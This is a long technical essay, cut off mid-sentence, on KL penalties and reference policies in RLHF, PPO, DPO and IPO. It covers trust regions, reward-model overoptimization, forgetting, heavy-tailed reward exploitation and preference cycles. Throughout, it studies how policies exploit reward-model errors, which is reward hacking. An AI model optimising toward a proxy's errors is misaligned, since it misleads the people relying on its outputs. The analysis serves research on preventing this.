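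On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82, and the best penalty on KL divergence from the latest policy averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy much worse than random. This is good evidence for limiting each update when a trainer reuses each batch, at least for small networks learning from scratch.

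Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability ratio past 1.2, but updates made for other actions can still push it past that value. *Mirror Learning (2022)* notes that PPO fails to constrain the size of an update, whether in KL or in probability ratios, yet stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization (2024)* also notes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but says a more general theory still gives it guarantees of improvement and convergence.

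### Why a frozen anchor breaks the proof

All three methods measure change from the latest policy, and the TRPO proof shows why. Suppose a trainer keeps π_0 as the anchor in every round. If the samples also come from π_0, the bound remains valid but never changes, so later rounds only find the round 1 policy again. If the samples come from the latest policy π_t and only the penalty is measured from π_0, the expression is no longer a lower bound on V, because a policy can be close to π_0 but far from π_t. For such a policy, the surrogate may be badly wrong while the penalty is almost zero.

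A frozen reference indirectly limits the size of a single step if it keeps policies very close to the starting model. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, runs from 0 to 1 and is at most √(KL/2). If two successive policies are both within K nats of the starting model, the total variation distance between them is therefore at most √(2K). When K = 0.02, this bound is 0.2, which still restricts the step. When K is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and no longer rules out any step. Preference training often moves a policy much further than half a nat. The Claude run that Dong and colleagues cite had moved about 25 nats.

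Moving the anchor, however, does not limit total drift. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, KL is proportional to the squared distance moved. After a hundred updates of 0.01 nats each in random directions, the policy is about 1 nat from the start on average. If the updates all go in the same direction, it ends 100 nats away, because it has moved a hundred times as far as in one update and the KL is ten thousand times as large. Every update stays within its limit in both cases. A consistent error in the reward pushes the policy in one direction, so it produces the larger drift.

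Preference training with PPO therefore commonly uses two anchors, the frozen base model and the latest policy. Huang and colleagues describe modern policy-gradient methods as adding both a KL penalty towards the base model and clipped importance weights, which let a trainer reuse a batch. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% under the base model and has 40% under the latest policy. Raising it to 44% gives a ratio of 1.1 to the latest policy, which clipping allows. Its log ratio to the base model is 1.48, so with β = 0.1 the KL penalty takes 0.15 off the score. Cutting the token back to 10% in one update would reduce this penalty to zero, but if the token's advantage is negative, clipping stops rewarding the cut at 32%, a ratio of 0.8 to the latest policy.

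Iterative DPO with a frozen reference is anchored only to that reference. Its loss doesn't measure distance from the latest policy, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to keep each update small. Both its objective and TRPO's contain a KL term, but that alone doesn't give it TRPO's guarantee.

### What a moving anchor does to errors

Besides keeping estimates usable within a round, the moving anchor changes how errors combine between rounds. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, studied both kinds of penalty in Markov decision processes, the standard model of decisions made in steps. They showed that if a fixed penalty ranges from l to u, the policy that is best under it falls short of the original optimum by at most (u − l)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the penalty is instead for divergence from the previous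 policy, and the steps are exact, the average shortfall over K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

The error analysis by Geist and colleagues supports regularisation less than its practical success suggests. With a fixed penalty, the bound on accumulated error is "no better nor worse" than with no penalty. With a moving anchor, the bound spreads the influence of errors over all rounds, so the last few no longer dominate. But this bound adds up the sizes of the errors, so an error of +1 followed by one of −1 counts as 2. Geist and colleagues note that bounding the size of the sum would be much better, because noise could then cancel.

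*Leverage the Average (2020)* proves a bound of that kind for value iteration, a method that repeatedly re-estimates the value of each action. With a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, exponents add up from round to round, as in the accumulation formula of the previous section. The new policy therefore ranks actions by the sum, or equivalently the average, of all past value estimates. The bound depends on the size of the averaged error, so independent, zero-mean errors average out over many rounds.

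A small example shows how much this helps. Suppose a good response is 0.5 points better than a bad one, and each round's estimate of the gap has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. After t rounds, the true gap adds up to 0.5t, while the standard deviation of the total noise grows only to 2√t. The last row adds a judge that favours the bad response by 0.8 points every time.

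| | 1 round | 4 rounds | 16 rounds | 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated true gap | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Standard deviation of accumulated noise | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Chance that the good response ranks first | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| The same chance with a biased judge | 44% | 38% | 27% | 12% |

A systematic error grows linearly with t, as the signal does, so averaging never reduces it relative to the signal. Averaging does remove the noise that sometimes hid the error, so the policy makes that error more consistently.

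With a frozen reference and a fresh estimate each round, the chances stay at 60% and 44%. A trainer can improve on that without moving the reference by fitting the comparisons from all rounds together, as Dong and colleagues do. The pooled estimate has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the accumulated one, so it gives the same chances as in the table. But the policy acts more strongly on the accumulated estimate. If the two responses start with equal probabilities, β = 1, and the biased judge reports a gap of −0.3 every round without noise, then after 64 rounds the good response has a probability of 43% with a frozen reference and about one in 200 million with a replaced reference.

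The judge determines how much of the error in preference training is noise. With a fixed reward model, the error varies between rounds only because the policy happens to produce different responses. New human labels add the raters' lapses of attention, which average out, and their shared tastes, which don't. Even the noise may not be independent between rounds, because deep reinforcement learning reuses networks and overlapping data, as *StaQ (2025)* points out. In the simple environments that paper tested, the averaged error still fell below the latest round's error as training went on. But if the errors of every pair of rounds have a correlation of 0.25, averaging can at most halve the noise. The proof in *Leverage the Average* also assumes that each policy update is solved exactly, which a few gradient steps on a large network don't achieve.

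*Leverage the Average* adds a fixed anchor to the moving one through an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. The plain average then becomes a moving average that gives older estimates less weight. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal (2022)* finds a trade-off in which a stronger KL penalty towards the previous policy makes learning more robust to sampling error, while the entropy term speeds up convergence.

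The same arithmetic applies when the fixed anchor is the starting model. With the previous section's weights of 1 on the frozen reference and 4 on the latest policy, each round keeps 80% of what earlier rounds contributed and adds a fifth of the new estimate. In the long run, the noise falls to a third of its single-round level, because this moving average reduces noise as much as averaging nine independent rounds. The judge's error of 0.8 points settles at 0.8, the same as with the frozen reference alone, whereas it would reach 51 points after 64 rounds with a replaced reference alone.

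## Why does distance from the starting model predict damage?

Two harms tend to grow with the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model is trained on responses from the starting model or one close to it, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away. Training on a narrow set of prompts can also erode abilities that the starting model had. These harms are the reason to limit total distance, since trust-region proofs justify only small steps. However, distance is only a proxy for the causes of these harms, and it sometimes fails to predict them.

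### Overoptimization curves

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would require fresh human labels at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy never trained on.

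They optimised with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its KL from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

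The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak, and the rest of each curve follows from it. The table shows the gain as a share of the peak gain.

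| KL as a multiple of the KL at the peak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | −11% |
| Best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% | −234% |

A limit on distance therefore doesn't have to be precise. With reinforcement learning, stopping at half or twice the best KL keeps more than nine-tenths of the gain, but going to eight times the best KL leaves the policy worse than it was before training.

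Repeated rounds can cover that distance quickly. Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the closed-form solution, multiplying the reward in the exponent by a total of s raises the average proxy reward by s · σ² and moves the policy to a KL of s² · σ²/2 nats from the starting model. The gain is therefore σ · √(2 · KL), which explains the square root. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported a nearly linear relation between reward and the square root of KL during training. If each round reaches the exact solution and that policy becomes the next reference, s grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and KL grows with the square of that number. A policy that reached the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve after two rounds would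 be at four times that KL after four rounds and nine times after six.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every proxy gain is a gain in true quality, however hard the policy optimises. That share is half when quality and noise have equal variances. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse on the kinds of answers the policy moves towards. In their example, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, so the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

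In the same experiments, the KL penalty itself had little benefit. Most runs didn't use one, and when the researchers added a penalty towards the initial policy, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping the run early. Penalised runs reached higher proxy reward at a given KL, but not measurably higher gold reward. On this evidence, limiting the total distance is worthwhile, and a frozen reference is one of several ways to do it.

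That evidence comes from single runs against a fixed reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also observe that PPO's built-in limit on movement from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial policy, but they don't know why.

DPO overoptimizes too, even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted them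 with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Runs with a weak penalty typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while KL continued to rise. A trainer could not have seen this decline in the usual statistics, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards was closely related to the quality of a checkpoint.

These runs all had a frozen reference, so freezing alone doesn't enforce a tight limit. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses widens. If each pair appears in the data with only one label, no opposing label limits the gap. The cap of R/β nats derived earlier then does little to limit KL, because R, the range of the fitted rewards, can keep growing. IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared difference between the gap and a fixed target, so overshooting the target raises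 the loss. At the same penalty strength, IPO ended at lower KL and overoptimized less.

### How much distance the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduce overoptimization, but they found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating training as a selection problem. The true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raters compare M pairs, and the policy then chooses a response. If the policy's KL from the starting model is at most K, then:

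gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The K in this bound gives the same square-root law as before. The other term comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. The best of that many random draws is only about σ · √(2 · log(2pM)) above average, and the comparisons give no information about any other response. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't justify moving further from the starting model.

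The distance that the data supports grows very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add log 10, or 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so we can be more confident that the reward grows slowly with M than that it follows √(log M) exactly.

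The figures in nats don't carry over directly to a training run. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and their best-of-n runs stopped at about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. The theory also assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on their rewards, so it doesn't cover rounds in which an improved policy writes the new responses. The theory does fit a pipeline that trains its reward model once and then runs many rounds against it. The data in that pipeline supports a fixed distance from the starting model, and repeatedly replacing the reference can take the policy well past that distance.

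### Loss of other abilities

A policy can also get worse at tasks that the reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this forgetting by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and measured how far each model's scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, instruction following and programming. Among models with equal accuracy on the new task, scores fell much less for those trained with reinforcement learning.

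KL(π_0 ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a cleaner test, a small network was trained to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, then checked to see whether it could still classify pictures of clothing. There the same measure explained 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

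KL and forgetting could be correlated because longer or more aggressive training raises both. Shenfeld and colleagues have stronger evidence than the correlation because they also changed KL deliberately. The parity task allows many correct labellings, and they calculated the one closest to the starting network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The training method therefore affected forgetting mainly through how far the policy ended up from the starting model.

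The advantage of reinforcement learning appears to come from on-policy sampling. On the science task, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models moved as far from it as supervised fine-tuning did.

None of the GRPO runs used a KL penalty, so the study is rather weak evidence that trainers need a frozen reference to control distance, though it is good evidence that distance matters for forgetting. It covers only single training runs on one task at a time, at moderate scale. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanism to explain why moving away from the starting model on the new task disrupts old abilities.

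The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_0), whereas the measure that predicts forgetting is KL(π_0 ‖ π). When the policy almost stops giving one of the reference's responses, the penalty changes little, but KL(π_0 ‖ π) rises sharply. If the reference gives each of two responses half the time and the policy gives one of them 99.9999% of the time, the penalty is 0.69 nats and KL(π_0 ‖ π) is 6.2 nats. The two measures agreed closely in the parity experiment, where KL(π ‖ π_0) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, but they are likely to diverge when a policy becomes very concentrated.

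For rewards of 1 or 0, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, provided the set of available policies is convex and some regularity conditions hold. That policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Iterative training that replaces the reference each round approaches the same policy if each round is solved exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the reward alone does not favour this policy, since a policy that gives the same correct answer every time scores just as well. Only a KL penalty favours one over the other.

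The two results are compatible, since one describes the path of idealised training and the other describes the objective. But real updates are noisy, and without a penalty the objective doesn't correct a policy that drifts from one set of correct answers to another, while a frozen reference pulls it back. Dymetman identifies a limit to this protection. Most networks can't represent the ideal policy exactly, and a very weak penalty then favours extra accuracy over closeness to that ideal. In a toy case with five responses, once the penalty is weak enough, a policy that is 98% correct but far from the ideal scores higher than one that is 93% correct and close to it.

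### When a small KL hides a large problem

KL is an average over responses, so it can stay small while a policy exploits something very rare. Rewards are heavy-tailed when extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such rewards, for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit.

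Their construction raises the probability of a score above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c points to the average. Suppose the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t². With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the new policy produces such a response once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100 million, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.01 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same ten-point gain requires a KL of only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability instead falls exponentially, as exp(−t), a ten-point gain requires close to 10 nats at any high threshold. When the extreme scores are errors, true quality stays about the same despite the higher average score, and the KL is too small to reveal the problem. In the closed-form solution, heavy tails make the normalizing constant Z infinite at every penalty strength, so no optimal policy exists.

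Current reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence from the starting model by more than 13 nats and its average reward by about 0.02 points. Clipping the reward to a fixed range also removes the problem in principle.

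Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall instead. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, which looks like a more pressing problem for current training than heavy-tailed errors. A reward model that is consistently wrong in one direction can do harm without any extreme scores.

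The starting model may be a poor standard of acceptable behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base policy that learned to imitate a trusted person. When it is uncertain what the person would do, the policy gives some probability to several actions, including bad ones, and an optimiser can pick whichever scores best. The paper describes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

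If the imitator gives weight w to a hypothesis about how the person behaves, a policy that follows that hypothesis exactly is at most log(1/w) nats from the imitator, however long the response. Even a one-in-a-million hypothesis is therefore within 13.8 nats, less than the roughly 25 that the Claude run described earlier had moved. Real language models aren't exact Bayesian imitators, so this is a reason for suspicion rather than a forecast. The concern applies whether the reference is fixed or replaced each round, but replacing it makes the problem worse, because once one round has raised the behaviour to half of all responses, the next can adopt it fully by moving only log 2, or 0.7 nats.

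The paper's remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which withholds probability from actions that the trusted person might never take. The paper proves that a penalty for diverging from this imitator can be at least as strong as one for diverging from the person's actual policy. The drawback is that the system must sometimes decline to act and ask for human help.

### Does retraining the reward model remove the need for a limit?

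If a reward model fails because the policy's responses no longer resemble its training data, an obvious response is to retrain it each round on newly labelled responses from the current policy. The usual reason, given in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that reward models become badly calibrated at high rewards because the initial model's responses mostly earn low ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used this approach, but also restarted each policy run from the supervised fine-tuned model.

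The overoptimization curve gives an optimistic forecast for retraining. Gao and colleagues suppose that k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, with a fresh reward model each time and the same constants a and b. The total gain becomes:

gain = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The best distance and the gold reward at that distance are then both k times as large. Four rounds would give four times the gain at sixteen times the KL. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to break down beyond some number of rounds but did not test it.

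Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining helped a lot. In round 1, gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats, but in round 4, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model still had positive gold reward at such distances. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Most methods improved little after three rounds, however, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the mismatch between proxy and gold scores grew again once the policy moved well beyond the latest data.

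The starting checkpoint also mattered, and restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the latest weights overoptimized early and did not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. This result is weak evidence about the effect of a frozen reference, because the penalty strength was 0.0001 and a policy 200 nats away lost only 0.02 points. It shows the value of resetting the weights when almost nothing else holds the policy back. Dong and colleagues used a far stronger penalty and saw no harm from continuing.

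These results also suggest that exploitation depends on distance from the reward model's data, and that distance from the starting model is a good substitute only while the data comes from that model. Retraining the reward model moves its data along with the policy, which makes a moving limit more reasonable. Retraining doesn't similarly address forgetting, because new labels on the training prompts carry no information about abilities that those prompts don't exercise. Forgetting is therefore still a reason to measure distance from the starting model.

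In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining the reward model can even sustain the exploitation of its errors. The policy's responses determine what the reward model learns next, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time new labels correct the error, the policy has moved to another region that the data doesn't cover. Training that accounted for the policy's influence on the reward model would discount overrated responses. They derive the gradient term that standard training omits and add an approximation of it to the objective.

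In their main simulation, a policy chooses ten numbers and a small neural network learns to score them from the 50 most recent samples. True quality rises at first, then stays far from its best value. Widening the network's layers from 32 to 256 units largely removes the collapse. Keeping every past sample also brings the policy close to the optimum, but keeping only the last 500 does not reliably help. The result from keeping every sample, like Wolf and colleagues' results, favours pooling the data from all rounds. The collapse occurs despite a fixed penalty on the squared size of the numbers, which stands in for a KL penalty against a frozen reference policy. The simulation used only one fairly weak setting for this penalty, so a stronger one might have prevented the collapse.

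Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, picking the best of eight responses each time. On truthfulness questions, the version with their correction won 63% of comparisons with standard training, excluding ties. That version needs access to the true preferences when it selects a response. A more practical version, which estimates the correction from changes in the reward model, won 55%.

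The stronger result is harder to interpret because the "true" preferences came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. The correction therefore pulled the policy towards responses that are likely under the starting model, much as a frozen reference would. No run added an ordinary KL penalty for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from anticipating the reward model's updates.

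Retraining on fresh labels also repeats any error that the raters share. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between what people label and what they intend as a separate source of overoptimization, which a gold reward model can't capture. Only some limit on the policy's movement restricts how far training can shift it toward these errors.

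## Does a frozen reference make repeated rounds settle down?

With a fixed reward and exact updates, training with a frozen reference settles after one round, because every later round has the same solution. This result requires each response to have a reward that doesn't depend on other responses. Many judges only choose between two responses, so a response's score is its win rate, which depends on the responses it is compared with. If the policy generates those responses, each update changes the win rates used in the next update. A frozen reference may then be too weak to make the rounds settle.

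### A target that moves with the policy

Chen and colleagues study this problem with identity preference optimization (IPO). In place of a reward, IPO uses w(y), the probability that y beats a response drawn from whatever source supplies the samples. The solution has the same form as before:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z

A trainer doesn't need to calculate w. IPO pushes the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response towards 0.5. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the target for A's reward minus B's is +0.5 in 73% of comparisons and −0.5 in the rest. The average is 0.23, which is the gap IPO learns if A and B are the only responses. DPO learns a gap of 1 from the same comparisons. If raters prefer A 99.99% of the time, IPO learns a gap of 0.5 and DPO learns a gap of 9.2.

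DPO's target can change too. Chen and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, its solution depends on the sampling source unless preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their model of repeated training, introduced earlier, gives the current policy a share α of the reference and a share λ of the samples. A fixed source supplies the other samples. If w_t(y) is the win rate against round t's samples, each round gives:

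log π_(t+1)(y) = α · log π_t(y) + (1 − α) · log π_0(y) + w_t(y)/β + constant

A frozen reference has α = 0 and a replaced one has α = 1. If λ = 0, the win rates never change and training with a frozen reference again settles in one round, but difficulties start when λ is above zero.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and raters prefer rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock, each with probability 0.8, a margin of a = 0.3 over an even split. If the policy gives each answer a third of the time, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the equal mixture is a resting point where the policy doesn't change.

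To see whether a policy returns to that point, take a frozen reference that gives each answer a third, fully on-policy sampling and β = 0.1. Suppose noise has moved the policy slightly, to 40% rock. Exact IPO rounds then give:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 40% | 32% | 17% | 32% | 77% | 13% | 1% | 85% | 15% |
| Scissors | 30% | 24% | 43% | 56% | 12% | 2% | 86% | 14% | 1% |
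| Paper | 30% | 44% | 40% | 13% | 10% | 86% | 14% | 1% | 84% |

The small deviation grows into large swings. The frozen reference still limits the policy's total distance from it, which is only 0.66 nats in round 6. But the round 6 policy is 3.1 nats from the round 5 policy. The penalty has no term for that jump, since it depends only on distance from the reference, which is about the same for both policies.

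A common progress check is to compare each model only with its predecessor. This would also miss the problem, because it would show steady improvement. The round 6 policy wins 69% of comparisons with the round 5 policy, and round 7 beats round 6 by the same margin. Yet every policy in the table wins exactly half its comparisons with one that picks an answer at random.

At β = 0.5 the same deviation dies out, and after three rounds every answer is within 0.3 percentage points of a third. Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that locate the change. The equal mixture is unstable if:

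α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

Rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if:

α + (λ/(2β)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

P is the table of win probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the table of margins can stretch a vector. For this cycle it is a · √3, or 0.52. With fully on-policy sampling, the thresholds for β are:

| Share α of the current policy in the reference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
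|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable if β is below | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.2 | any value |
| Convergence guaranteed if β is above | 0.26 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 26 | no value |

Between the two thresholds, a policy close to the equal mixture returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that start further away.

A frozen reference lets the rounds settle only if the penalty is strong enough. Below β = 0.17, the swings persist. Every mixed reference needs a stronger penalty than this to settle, and if the reference is replaced each round, no penalty is strong enough. The KL divergence from the equal mixture to the policy then grows every round. With fixed rewards, however, replacing the reference moves the policy closer to the best response every round.

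With a replaced reference and β = 0.1, a small deviation doubles every round. At β = 1, doubling takes about 47 rounds, so the deviation would barely grow in a pipeline that stops after three.

Near an even split, DPO responds to a small deviation four times as strongly as IPO, because the log-odds of a preference change four times as fast as its probability. With a frozen reference, DPO makes the same cycle unstable whenever β is below about 0.69. Dong and colleagues used β = 0.1, far below that, but their judge was a reward model that gave each response one score, which can't produce a cycle.

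### How general is the convergence condition?

The proof compares two policies as they go through the same round. Part of the gap between their log probabilities after the round carries over from the gap before it, in proportion to α. The rest comes from differences in win rates, which depend on how differently the two policies sample. If every round shrinks the total gap by at least a fixed factor, repeated rounds converge to the same policy from any starting point.

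The condition is stricter than necessary, because ‖P − ½‖ includes every margin, even those outside any cycle. With only two responses, no cycle is possible, and the policy settles in one round under a frozen reference at any β. But if raters prefer one of the two 73% of the time and β = 0.1, the left side of the condition is 1.15, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The guarantee becomes extremely conservative when there are many responses. Chen and colleagues show that ‖P − ½‖ is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses. For a thousand responses, this bound guarantees convergence with a frozen reference only if β is above about 250. They also give a tighter bound for preference tables in which most pairs are evenly matched.

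Measuring the gap between two policies by their largest difference in any log probability removes the dependence on K. If the log probabilities differ by at most ε, the probabilities differ by at most ε in total, and any win rate differs by at most λ · m · ε, where m is the largest margin in the table. Rounds therefore converge whenever α + λ · m/β is below 1. Margins never exceed ½, so with a frozen reference and exact IPO updates, rounds converge for any β above 0.5, regardless of the preferences or the number of responses.

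Sampling less from the current policy also helps. With a frozen reference, λ = 0.5 halves both thresholds for the rock-paper-scissors cycle. But the policy may then settle on the wrong ranking. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Against an equal mix of all three, B's average win rate is 66% and A's is 51%, so IPO favours B even though A beats both B and C head-to-head. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that every fixed sampling distribution fails in this way for some preferences, and that sampling good responses more often can correct the ranking.

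### When raters agree on a ranking

Cycles may be rare, so the other half of the analysis covers preferences with a clear order. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked and the preference between two responses never gets weaker as they get further apart in the ranking. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property.

When the reference is replaced each round, the top response's advantages add up across rounds, as fixed rewards do. From some round on, the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, falls every round and approaches zero. The published proof assumes that some samples come from a fixed source. If the top response strictly beats all the others, the result also holds with fully on-policy sampling, because the top response's probability never falls and its odds against each other response grow by at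 least a fixed factor per round.

This is a mild form of entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on the response that raters prefer to every other. That is the aim of training when a question has one right answer. It is harmful when several answers are nearly as good and users benefit from variety, or when a flawed judge produced the ranking.

On-policy sampling sharpens the policy further. Suppose there are two good answers and 98 bad ones. Both good answers nearly always beat the bad ones, and one good answer beats the other 73% of the time. If all 100 are equally likely to be sampled, the two good answers have almost the same win rate, and a first round at β = 0.1 leaves the odds between them near 52 to 48. By then they make up three-quarters of the policy's output, so in the next round they are mostly compared with each other. By the third round the odds are about 6 to 1. They stay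 near that level if the reference is frozen, but keep growing if it is replaced.

For any α below 1, total collapse can't happen. The earlier limit of 1/(β(1 − α)) still applies, so the log-odds between two responses end up within 10 points of their value in the starting model for a frozen reference at β = 0.1, and within 100 for α = 0.9. Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound on the top response's eventual share:

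1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2β(1 − α))) − 1)

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest difference in win rate against the fixed source between neighbours in the ranking. If all samples come from the current policy, λ = 1 and δ = 0, so the bound is vacuous in the case that should concentrate the policy most. When λ < 1, the bound is weak. With λ = 0.5, a smallest difference of 0.1 and β = 0.1, it is above zero only when α exceeds 0.82.

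The bound also leaves out how the starting model ranks the responses. In Chen and colleagues' update formula, each round adds the starting model back in when α is below 1. If the starting model's log-odds are 5 points against the best response, those 5 points remain in the final policy. This contradicts their claim that the reference has little effect on collapse because repetition dilutes any fixed influence.

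Simulations of the updates tested the theory on tables of four responses built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. Each pair's win probability was based on the difference between their scores on one randomly chosen quality. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. On the cyclic tables, a larger α or a smaller β increased the average size of the swings, though individual tables varied widely. On the transitive tables, the same changes drove entropy close to zero.

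The simulations support the formulas on preferences less regular than rock-paper-scissors. They ran for 3,000 rounds with exact updates and no language model, so they can't show whether training with a few noisy rounds behaves this way. They also don't measure how often real preferences cycle, because their cycles come from switching the quality between pairs. Even with that switching, only about 2% of these tables were cyclic.

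### Keeping two distances at once

When preferences cycle, no single response is best, and the natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equilibrium also represents divided raters better than a reward does. In its example, three groups of raters of nearly equal size disagree about three responses. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches it to another. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time and changes gradually as the groups' sizes change.

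Training against the latest policy, with a penalty only for distance from that policy, doesn't reach the equilibrium. It is the α = 1 case again. The average of all the policies does approach the equilibrium, but using that average means storing every past model and running it. Methods that make the last policy converge combine the two penalties met earlier, with weight β on the starting model and τ on the latest policy. They maximise:

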